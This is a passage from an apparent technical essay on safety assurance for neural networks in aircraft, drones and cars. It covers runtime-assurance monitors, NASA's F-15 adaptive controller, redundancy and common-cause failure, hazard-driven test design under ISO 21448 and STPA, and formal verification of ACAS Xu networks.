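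Severity also doesn't measure how hard a network is to check. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a slower algorithm, so testers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input, as they can for the collision-avoidance networks. Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance for it at level D, using evidence about its design, data, training and test results. Testing a camera network at the same level would require people to label every image. The agreement shows that the FAA's approach can work for a simple advisory function, but it provides little evidence about vision networks or higher levels.

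There is not yet enough service experience to show which approach leads to fewer accidents. On the arguments alone, the strongest position seems to be that severity should determine how good the network has to be and how independently someone must check it, while measurements should determine whether it passes. The process tasks are necessary to make the measurements believable, but adding more helps only if they can reveal an error in the network or a flaw in the evidence about it. Checking for mislabelled umbrellas can do this, but MC/DC of the program that multiplies the weights does little more than confirm that the program works.

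It is less clear whether good performance should ever lower the grade. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft of Issue 3, EASA proposes to lower the required assurance level by one if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

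Granting a lower level could get a useful warning system into cockpits sooner, and if the system works, delaying it also leads to deaths. However, a lower level removes some checks or makes them less independent, and the claimed benefit is credible partly because of those checks. EASA should therefore require evidence of the benefit that meets the original level before it grants the lower one.

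## Limiting a network's effect with monitors and backups

Nagy and Sivapragasam advise projects to reduce a learned function's control until it reaches category 3, where independent safeguards stand between the function and an accident. Designers can do this by surrounding the network with simpler components. Engineers then have to show that a dangerous command never reaches the motors, rather than that the network never gives one, which is usually impossible to prove. Much of the evidence concerns components that people can specify, read and test in the ordinary way.

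### Runtime assurance step by step

One such arrangement is *runtime assurance*. In its simplest form, it consists of a monitor, a switch and a backup controller, which repeat the same steps in every control cycle:

1. The network reads the state of the machine and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts what the machine will do if it carries out the command, and compares the prediction with a safety limit.
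3. If the prediction stays within the limit, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it doesn't, the switch removes the command, and the backup takes over with a manoeuvre that engineers have already verified, such as braking to a hover.
5. When the danger is over, the switch returns control to the network, either at once or after some further conditions hold.

Suppose a drone must not cross a *geofence*, a boundary defined on a map. It is flying straight towards the boundary at 10 metres per second, and the backup controller can slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 10² / (2 × 4), or 12.5 metres, to stop. If the monitor and motors take half a second to react, the drone covers another 5 metres, and its position estimate may be wrong by 2 metres. The switch to the backup therefore has to begin at least 19.5 metres before the boundary.

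The monitor can calculate the remaining margin as

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*a*) − *vt* − *e*

where *d* is the distance to the boundary, *v* the speed, *a* the braking rate, *t* the reaction time and *e* the position error. The backup has to take over before *h* falls below zero.

This formula doesn't depend on the network's weights. It takes a few lines of code, which engineers can trace to a requirement and test to the highest assurance level. But they now have to prove that its numbers are right. If a tailwind reduces the braking rate to 3, the stopping distance grows to 16.7 metres, and the backup has to take over 23.7 metres before the boundary.

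Some systems correct the network's command instead of replacing it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe a filter that looks for the safe command *u* closest to the command the network wants, *u*_des:

minimise ‖*u*_des − *u*‖², subject to *ḣ* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes under the command *u*, and α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin increases. If α(*h*) is 0.5*h* per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink at up to 10 metres per second, a margin of 2 metres at up to 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero not at all. The filter leaves most commands unchanged when the aircraft is far from the limit and becomes stricter as the aircraft gets closer.

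Hobbs and colleagues expect this to produce smoother interventions than a switch. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and in some states there may be no safe command.

### A neural-network wingman

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash to find its safety requirements before anyone developed the system. In the test, a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person.

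The wingman has three layers of protection. The filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence. A separate envelope monitor hands control to a safety pilot if a quantity such as speed or the wing's angle to the airflow exceeds its limit. The safety pilot, who is on board throughout, can also take over at any time. A control selector switches between the pilot's commands and the filtered ones.

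The analysis starts from five losses (Hobbs and colleagues call them accidents): death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Six hazards can lead to them, and each hazard has a safety constraint:

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aircraft gets too close to another aircraft or to terrain | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Keep the minimum separation |
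| The aircraft loses control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Maintain control |
| The aircraft leaves its allowed airspace | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage, consequences of entering prohibited airspace | Stay inside the allowed airspace |
| The aircraft manoeuvres too aggressively | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Stay within the limits of the pilot and the structure |
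| The aircraft does not keep its data until someone can copy it | Failure of the mission | Store the data until then |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | Failure of the mission | Carry them out |

The detailed tables contain only five requirements for the signal from the network to the filter. Developers should penalise unsafe behaviour in training or train the network with the filter in place. The network should output a default value if it develops a fault and stay synchronised with the other components. Its faults should be reported to the pilot, and its data should be recorded. No requirement forbids the network from proposing an unsafe command, so the burden of stopping one falls on the filter.

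For the filter's output there are 16 requirements. Under some of them, the filter or its controls must:

- work in every state that the envelope monitor allows
- check whether the inputs are plausible, and alert the pilot if they aren't
- use the network's last command if the network stops sending commands
- finish each calculation within its share of the control cycle
- alert the pilot if there is no safe command
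- warn the crew before they switch the filter back on if the aircraft is already outside the geofence or too close to the lead

Hobbs and colleagues call these tables work in progress. The tables do not specify how often the filter may miss a dangerous command or correct a safe one, and a tester would need both limits to decide whether the filter passes.

The network, the filter and the envelope monitor all use the same position reports. If the lead's reported position is wrong by 100 metres, the network will steer for the wrong place and the filter will calculate the separation with the same error. A plausibility check may catch a sudden jump, but it could easily miss an error that grows slowly. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window, to catch such errors, and they allow flights only in daylight and good weather. They also rely on the pilot to avoid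 the lead's jet wash, because the filter does not account for it and could steer the wingman into it.

An unmanned version would lose this protection. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) observe that safety assurance in aviation currently relies on automation handing authority to a human. Without a pilot on board, the wingman would need another independent way to locate the lead.

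### Limited authority on NASA's F-15

Designers can also limit how much a network contributes. A conventional controller calculates the main command, the network adds a correction, and a limiter restricts the correction's size or rate of change. Engineers then verify that the aircraft remains safe with any correction the limiter lets through.

NASA used this approach on a heavily modified F-15 fighter, which it flew with the network active in 2006. The network kept learning in flight and adjusted the roll, pitch and yaw commands to help the pilot after a failure, such as a jammed stabilator (a movable tail surface).

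In the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) project, the network ran on a separate research processor, while the limits and safety monitors ran in the flight-critical one (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). The four redundant flight control computers were level A, and the network's single computer was level B (Burken and Larson, 2009, *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*). Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* calls these grades "classes", so they may not correspond exactly to the DO-178 levels.

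The project also tried to prove stability by Lyapunov methods, which can show mathematically that a system's errors stay bounded. Burken and Larson describe the result as inconclusive. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, however, Larson, Burken and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The accounts may differ because a proof about idealised equations need not settle how the real aircraft would behave.

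The engineers therefore assumed that the network's output could fail in the worst way at any time. They took the worst failure to be a *hardover*, a command that quickly moves a control surface to one side and holds it there. The pilot required that a disengagement change the aircraft's acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

Larson and colleagues' original monitor watched quantities such as acceleration and disengaged the network when one exceeded its limit. When they inserted a hardover in pitch, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. A hardover in roll did not trip the monitor because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, but they judged the response unacceptable.

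They added a *floating limiter*, which monitors the network's command instead of the aircraft's response, so it can act sooner. The command can change quickly within a window that slowly follows it. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the aircraft reverts to its conventional controller. With this limiter, the acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g.

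Burken and Larson say the project verified the system by limiting the size of the inputs from the network's computer. The limiter thus replaced a proof that the network would always learn the right correction, but the software still needed ordinary verification. Larson and colleagues describe a formal programme with a test procedure for each requirement, a witness for each result, coverage of the software's paths, deliberate failures and simulator trials with pilots.

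The limiter also left some hazards uncovered. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that, with a jammed stabilator, the network generally improved the pitch response, but pilots experienced a tendency towards *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The limiter was designed to stop runaway commands while allowing small, rapid changes. Engineers who had tested only for hardovers would have missed this problem.

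### When the network's test scope can shrink

Engineers can reasonably ask for less evidence about a network if the protection around it meets four conditions for the hazard in question:

- The monitor covers the hazard.
- It acts early enough for the backup to prevent the harm.
- The backup has a safe state that it can reach.
- The monitor does not share the network's inputs or blind spots.

A geofence monitor can meet the coverage condition with a position and some arithmetic. A monitor for people under a landing drone is much harder to build because it has to detect people, which is the task that required a network in the first place. A heat sensor helps on a cold night but is less useful over tarmac at body temperature. Runtime assurance therefore works best for hazards that engineers can define by distance, speed or acceleration. It is much less effective against perception mistakes,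 so the tests of the drone's person detector should stay as thorough as before unless another sensor can reliably catch its mistakes.

Whether there is a safe state depends on the machine and what it is doing at the time. A drone can usually hover until its battery runs low. An aeroplane rolling down a runway at 60 metres per second cannot stop at once, so if the monitor rejects the alignment network's guidance, something else has to steer.

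The network's own quality matters even with good protection. Suppose a network outputs an unsafe command once in 100 flight hours, and a sensor fault prevents the monitor from stopping it one time in 10,000. If the two are independent, an unsafe command gets through about once in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). If a worse network outputs one every hour, the rate rises to 10⁻⁴ per hour. This calculation leaves out errors in the monitor's code. Engineers have to deal with those through the monitor's assurance level, which should be level A if the monitor is all that prevents a catastrophe.

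### What needs more testing instead

The work saved on the network goes partly into the components that contain it:

| Part | What to test |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor | States just inside and just outside the limit, wrong or frozen inputs, missed dangers and false alarms |
| Switch | Loss of either command, conflicting signals, and whether a fault leaves control with the safer side |
| Backup | Every state in which the monitor may call on it, including high speeds and steep angles |
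| Transitions | Handovers at any point in a manoeuvre, the return to the network, and rapid switching back and forth |

Teams can easily neglect the transitions, because each component may pass its own tests. A backup that works perfectly when it takes over in level flight may still fail if it takes over halfway through a roll. Larson and colleagues tested for this by simulating each manoeuvre repeatedly and inserting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one simulated failure of the canards (small wings near the nose), the acceleration peaked at 11 g without the limiter, and some forward-fuselage loads exceeded 200% of the design limit. With the limiter, the acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g and the loads stayed well below 80% of the design limit.

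The pilots then deliberately disengaged the network during hard turns and rolls in flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that all these transitions were benign. NASA had ruled out larger simulated failures because a handover to the conventional controller could have disturbed the aircraft too much.

False alarms need testing too, because each one causes a transition that would not otherwise have happened. In a few simulations with severe failures, the floating limiter disengaged the network almost as soon as it came on. Burken and Larson count 14 disengagements by the limiter. Bosworth attributes the only safety disengagements in the results he summarises to very aggressive flying by the pilots, which suggests that a faulty network did not cause all of them.

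A monitor can also become too complex. NASA wanted one to calculate the loads on the F-15's structure in flight, but the model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough either. NASA instead allowed only manoeuvres and flight conditions with a predicted worst-case load within 70% of the design limit. This restriction limits what the system can do, but it is much easier to verify than a monitor that depends on a doubtful model.

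### Redundant channels and common causes

Designers may also use several networks and compare their outputs, as in the runway alignment system with its three-channel alarm. Suppose each of three channels gives a dangerously wrong position in one landing out of 1,000, so that *p* = 10⁻³, and the system uses the middle of the three values. One wrong value then does no harm. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same landing is

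3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

or about three landings in a million. This is slightly pessimistic, since two errors in opposite directions would still leave the correct value in the middle.

Now suppose 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as glare on the runway. These common-cause failures have a probability of 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴. The remaining failures, at 9 × 10⁻⁴ per channel, add about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the system's failure probability. The system is about 34 times as likely to fail as it would be if the channels failed independently.

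| Share of failures common to all channels | Probability that at least two of three fail | Improvement over one channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 330 times |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77 times |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | None |

Adding channels doesn't prevent failures with a common cause. With five independent channels, the probability that at least three fail is about 10⁻⁸, but the probability of a cause that affects all five is still 10⁻⁴. To make failure less likely, engineers have to reduce the common causes.

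Copies of one network offer the least protection, because the same weights give the same wrong answer to the same image. The F-15's four flight control computers could protect it against a broken computer, but not against a mistake in a program all four ran.

Three networks trained separately on the same images are only somewhat better. They learn from the same wrong labels, and none is trained on conditions missing from the images. Even without a shared mistake, their failures can coincide because some landings are harder than others. Suppose 1% of landings are in fog, where each network fails 10% of the time, and no network ever fails in clear weather. Each network still fails once in 1,000 landings overall. On a foggy landing, the probability that at least two of the three fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Over all landings, the probability is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than 90 times the figure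 for independent channels, even though the networks fail independently within the fog.

Diversity helps to the extent that it gives the channels different weaknesses. Changing the arrangement of layers or the random starting weights probably adds little, because the data stays the same. Having separate teams collect and label their own images can remove some shared mistakes, but fog will still affect every camera. A channel that uses a radio beam to find the runway would have different weaknesses, as would a hand-specified program that measures the runway's edges, though to a lesser degree. Even these can fail together if they receive the same wrong runway coordinates or follow the same mistaken requirement.

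Engineers can check a claim of independence by running all the channels on the same test landings. If two channels each fail on 100 of 100,000 landings and their failures are independent, they should fail together on 0.1 landings on average, so there will usually be no joint failures. Ten joint failures would mean that about 10% of each channel's failures are shared. This check cannot detect shared failures in conditions missing from the test landings, so the engineers also need a common cause analysis of the design.

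## Turning hazards into test conditions

The hazard assessment can also help engineers decide which conditions to test. To turn an entry such as "the drone injures a person on the ground" into a test, a tester has to know where to put the person, how to light the scene and which measurement would count as a failure.

### From one hazard to several tests

For the delivery drone that must not land on people, engineers could turn the main hazard into tests like this:

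1. They state the hazard in measurable terms: the drone is less than 3 metres above the ground while a person is in the landing area.
2. They find an unsafe control action that leads there. Here, the network gives "clear" although a person is present, and the drone keeps descending.
3. They look for contexts that make this action likely or especially dangerous. The person might be under an umbrella, lying down or walking towards the pad.
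4. They set a pass criterion: the drone never gets below 3 metres with a person in the landing area.
5. They choose a range for each condition, such as light from noon to dusk, wind from calm to the limit in the manual, and walking speeds up to 2 metres per second.
6. They choose the test level, which can be the network alone, a closed-loop simulation or the real drone.

The criterion for the network follows from the one for the drone. Suppose the drone descends at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, and a reaction time of half a second adds another. To stop 3 metres up, the network must therefore have detected the person by the time the drone is 5 metres up. An error at 20 metres is harmless if the network detects the person before then, but the same error at 5 metres creates the hazard.

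The calculation also affects which people the network must detect. From a height of 5 metres, the drone takes 2.5 seconds to reach the ground, and someone can walk 5 metres in that time. The network therefore has to detect people in a strip at least 5 metres wide around the landing area, so the test images need to show people in that strip as well as on the pad.

A second unsafe control action is to keep answering "not clear" over an empty pad until the battery runs low. This action needs its own tests, because a network that always answered "not clear" would otherwise pass every test.

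| Test level | Test | Pass criterion | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | Labelled images from 5 metres and above, with and without people | The right answer in every image from the last safe height | What the drone does after an error |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whole descents in wind, with people who stand or walk | Never below 3 metres with a person in the landing area | Differences between simulated and real images |
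| Real drone | A few of the worst descents, with a dummy on the pad | The same, measured by a separate tracking system | Most conditions, because each flight is slow and expensive |

It makes sense to run each test at the simplest level where the failure could appear. Images are enough to test how the network handles umbrellas, but a person who walks in during the descent requires a closed-loop test. If the engineers suspect that motor vibration blurs the camera image, they have to test in flight.

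### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that occur when nothing is broken. Engineers applying it look for weaknesses in the design, called functional insufficiencies, and for the *triggering conditions* that turn them into dangerous behaviour. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which covers an earlier edition, gives poor weather and poor-quality reflections as examples for sensors.

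According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers combine a triggering condition with an operational situation to get a test scenario. For example, low sun may blind a camera without hurting anyone if the road is empty, so it is worth testing low sun with a stationary lorry ahead.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
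| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers have to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level. For area 2, they can start from a list of suspected triggering conditions and measure the effect of each one. In the method described in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), engineers run the function without the suspected condition, then with it, and compare the results. If the condition degrades the function, it counts as a real triggering condition, and engineers can vary its strength to find the level at which the degradation begins.

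Suppose a car must detect an obstacle at least 40 metres away to stop in time. It detects one at 80 metres in clear air, 55 metres in light fog and 25 metres in dense fog. The fog density at which detection distance falls to 40 metres lies between the two fogs tested, so further tests should focus on that range. If the makers cannot improve the network, they can use that density as a limit on the car's operating conditions.

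In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) applied a triggering-condition analysis to a collision-avoidance function on a hardware-in-the-loop platform, where real control hardware runs with simulated surroundings.

Area 3 is harder because nobody can list unknown conditions. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee (2023) modelled scenes from real lidar recordings at Bosch with a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different factors depend on one another. He used statistical tests to select scenes for experts to search for new triggering conditions, then extended the model and retested it. The method still relies on experts to recognise what is unusual about a scene, but they have far fewer scenes to examine.

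Another approach is to generate scenes. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), an AI system writes scene layouts for a simulator, which runs the navigation software in them. A layout counts as a triggering condition if the safety margin falls below zero at any time during the run. The framework assigns all such layouts to area 3, which is too broad, because a failure in a narrow passage belongs in area 2 if engineers had already listed narrow passages as dangerous.

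### A highway pilot

Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, used STPA to look for unsafe scenarios in a carmaker's highway pilot, which drives the car on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. They divided the system into a strategic controller that sets the goal of the trip, a tactical one that plans manoeuvres and an operational one that follows the planned path. They identified 13 hazards and 24 control flows, and published ten of the unsafe control actions.

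The results are preliminary and stop at that list, with no tests of the car. The count covers only the strategic and operational controllers, although Yang and colleagues call the tactical controller the most critical for safety. The numbers therefore indicate how much a test plan would have to cover, but not whether the highway pilot is safe.

One hazard on the list is that the system does not steer or brake to avoid an object on the highway. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 15 metres before it starts braking and another 75 metres before it stops, so it has to detect a stationary object at least 90 metres ahead. A tester can check whether it does so with different objects and in different light.

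Now suppose the car is following a lorry that changes lanes and reveals the object only 60 metres ahead. Even if the network detects the object immediately, the car hits it at 19 metres per second unless the car can steer round it. Better perception cannot prevent this accident, so the tactical controller has to leave a longer gap behind lorries, and its pass criterion should be the length of that gap.

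### A drone trained by reinforcement learning

A single network that turns sensor readings directly into commands has no separate controllers to draw in a diagram. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission instead of the controller, training the network on the whole mission but testing it one phase at a time.

Their example is a simulated drone, modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0, that delivers packages in a forest. It has lidar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and must deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. The network trained for 20 million time steps. The mission has three subtasks:

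- take-off and flight from point to point
- obstacle avoidance
- descent and landing

The published results cover only obstacle avoidance. For this subtask, Senczyszyn and colleagues found four unsafe control actions, one for each of STPA's four categories. The tests in the right-hand column are suggested ways to look for each one separately.

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | A test that could reveal it |
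| --- | --- | --- |
| The drone does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching | Too close to an obstacle | A tree directly in its path |
| It makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle | Failure to recover from an excessive manoeuvre | An empty path with false lidar readings |
| It avoids the obstacle too late | Too close to an obstacle | Faster approaches and delayed readings |
| It does not turn strongly enough | Too close to an obstacle | Wide clusters of trees, and crosswinds |

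The framework then varies the conditions systematically. The proposed ranges are:

| Source | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation up to 0.5, up to 50% of the field of view blocked, readings up to 5 frames late |
| Actuators | Response up to 5 time steps late, random noise with a standard deviation up to 0.5 |
| Surroundings | Wind up to 40 miles per hour (18 metres per second), fog density from 0 to 1, moving obstacles |

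In the published tests, only the wind and the number of trees vary. The drone starts on one side of an obstacle and has to reach a target on the other side.

| Wind (metres per second) | Obstacle | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | One tree | 100% |
| 2.25 | One tree | 100% |
| 4.5 | One tree | 95% |
| 9 | One tree | 55% |
| 18 | One tree | 40% |
| 0 | Three trees | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues report 20 episodes each for the calm one-tree case, the three-tree case and the case with wind of 9 metres per second. The percentages for the other cases are also consistent with 20 episodes. If so, the 95% success rate at 4.5 metres per second would mean one failure, which is too few to estimate a failure rate with any precision.

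The large drop between 4.5 and 9 metres per second shows that the network's behaviour gets much worse somewhere in that range, so the obvious next step is to test at 5, 6, 7 and 8. The result at 18 is harder to interpret. That wind is faster than the drone's maximum permitted speed, so even a perfect controller might fail to make headway against it. Flying a conventional controller in the same wind would help separate the network's mistakes from the limits of the drone.

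A more serious problem is the definition of success. In calm air with one tree, all the runs counted as successes, yet the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. The analysis lists this event as a hazard, and its first safety constraint forbids it. The success rate evidently measures only whether the drone got past the tree.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles do not vary in size. The drone had not met their own constraint even in calm air. A tester should have recorded the smallest distance in each run and failed every run in which it was below 0.25 metres.

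They planned to retrain the network with 3 million time steps at each of the five wind levels and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left out the results for lack of space, so there is no evidence yet that the changes worked. A convincing retest would include wind speeds and gusts not used in the new training, because the network might learn to handle only those five levels.

The study shows that a hazard analysis can lead to a sensible set of tests, but not that RL-STPA finds more than ordinary testing, since an engineer without STPA would probably have tested wind too. Tests of the less obvious unsafe control actions, such as avoiding a tree that isn't there, would have been a better demonstration.

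### Why averages mislead

The drone's results also show why an average is a poor pass criterion. Its success rate is 78% when the five winds are weighted equally. If instead 60% of flights take place in calm air, 25% in wind of 2.25 metres per second, 10% at 4.5, 4% at 9 and 1% at 18, the same network's average is 97%. An operator could not tell from either figure that almost half the flights fail at 9 metres per second.

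Test data rarely contain the same mix of conditions as real operation. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that changing the proportion of image types can change the overall error rate, and that weather and camera set-ups also vary. Engineers should therefore report results separately for each dangerous condition, and should not let good results in easy conditions make up for bad results in dangerous ones.

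Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. Houben and colleagues mention a definition of corner cases as situations where a detector misses relevant objects at relevant locations. A pedestrian in front of the car is relevant, but one on the far pavement may not be.

Engineers can build this into the score by giving each error a weight that reflects its effect on the hazard. For example, a car drives at *v* = 14 metres per second towards a pedestrian, reacts in *t* = 0.5 seconds and brakes at *a* = 7 metres per second squared. If it first detects the pedestrian at a distance *d*, the share of its kinetic energy left on impact is

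*w* = (*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)) / *v*²

with *w* limited to the range from 0 to 1. The weight is zero from 21 metres upwards, because the car can stop in time. At 10 metres it is 0.79, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 12 metres per second.

Two networks each make 100 approaches:

| Network | First detection | Average distance | Average weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | At 30 metres every time | 30 metres | 0 |
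| B | At 60 metres in 95 approaches, at 10 metres in 5 | 57.5 metres | 0.039 |

B looks almost twice as good by average distance, but A is better by weighted error because it never hits anyone, while B hits five people.

The weighted score is still an average, so it can also hide differences between networks. A third network that hit every pedestrian at 2.8 metres per second would get the same score as B. It therefore seems best to use weighted scores for comparing networks and deciding what data to collect, and to keep an absolute limit, such as no collisions, for passing the test.

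Senczyszyn and colleagues define a weighted measure of this kind for the drone. Its penalty is

−5 × (0.25 − *d*) / 0.25

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres. Passing at 0.20 metres costs 1 point and passing at 0.05 metres costs 4. This would have distinguished a slight breach from a near collision, but the published table contains only success rates.

For collision-avoidance networks, the original lookup tables can supply the weights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the ACAS X family of systems scores every possible advisory and issues the one with the highest score. A tester can weight each wrong choice by subtracting its score from the best available score. The difference may be small if the network chooses a gentle left turn where the table scores a sharp one highest, but it should be large if the network chooses a turn towards the other aircraft.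 The weights are only as reliable as the tables, which depend on assumptions about how aircraft behave.

### When a hazard needs a proof

A network can behave differently in conditions that fall between the ones tested. Engineers should consider turning a hazard into a *proof obligation*, a requirement they must prove mathematically that the network meets, if a single rare input could cause a catastrophe and tests could easily miss it. This is feasible only if they can write the dangerous inputs and the forbidden outputs as inequalities, and the network is small enough for a tool to reach an answer.

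The drone's person detector fails the second condition, because nobody can define "a person is present" as inequalities between pixel values. Engineers can prove local robustness around chosen images, but this would not prove that the network detects people.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a partial way around this, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Researchers joined it to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a requirement such as "steer left if the aircraft is too far right" is easy to write down. A proof then covers every image the second network can generate, but not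 a real runway that looks different from those images.

The ACAS Xu networks meet all the conditions much better. Each takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. There are 45 networks because the system uses a different one for each of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and computes a score for five advisories:

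- clear of conflict (COC), with no turn
- weak left (WL) or weak right (WR), a turn of 1.5 degrees per second
- strong left (SL) or strong right (SR), a turn of 3 degrees per second

The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the standard properties, as *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes it, is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict". It applies to a specified region *X* of encounters. In symbols, for every encounter *x* in *X*,

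*y*_COC(*x*) > min(*y*_WL(*x*), *y*_WR(*x*), *y*_SL(*x*), *y*_SR(*x*))

where *y* is the score of each advisory.

The direction of the inequality matters because the lookup tables issue the advisory with the highest score, while the benchmark networks issue the one with the lowest. An engineer who copied a property from the tables without reversing the inequality would prove only the useless result that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory.

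A correct proof covers every encounter in *X*, including those nobody would think to test. But it applies to one network at one moment, and it does not show that the chosen turn is the right one, since a network that always turned towards the other aircraft would also satisfy this property.

### How solvers work and what they can prove

Most of the leading tools calculate bounds. They start with the range of each input and work out the range of possible values in each layer. If the final ranges rule out the forbidden output, the tool has proved the property.

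The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose two units both output *a*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a simple tool treats the two units separately and computes a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the problem into *a* below 0.5 and *a* above 0.5 shrinks the range to −0.5 to 0.5 in each half. Tools keep splitting until they prove the property, find an input that violates it or run out of time. Better tools also track how units depend on one another, so they need fewer splits.

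The researchers who developed the solver Reluplex published the ten standard ACAS Xu properties in 2017. Reluplex's proofs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) now allows 116 seconds for each problem. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, so the full set has 186 problems and takes at most six hours.

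α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 main track, it solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. These totals cover many kinds of network, so they do not measure success on ACAS Xu alone. The networks in the 2025 benchmarks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the tools could not necessarily verify the large ones.

Image networks are still difficult to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness problems for six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The tool left about 5% of the problems undecided, and 14% for the worst network. Although developers had trained these classifiers to be provably robust, the best one classified only 66% of small photographs both correctly and with a proof that the answer would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed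 by up to 2 levels out of 255.

Solvers can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, engineers who rely on a proof for a catastrophic hazard should repeat the proof with a second, independent tool and run every counterexample on the real network.

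Rounding also matters, because many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer rounds the result of each calculation. The competition treats counterexamples that violate a property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ as a separate case, because different software can give different answers so close to the limit. A proof for an aircraft should leave a margin larger than the installed network's rounding error.

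If a property does not hold, engineers may want to know how often it fails. Probabilistic tools, such as the one in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation. These bounds depend on how likely each encounter is in operation, which engineers have to estimate.

### Proving that a whole encounter is safe

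The hazard in collision avoidance is that two aircraft come too close, not that a network gives a particular advisory. To prove that the aircraft cannot come too close, engineers have to include their movement in the analysis.

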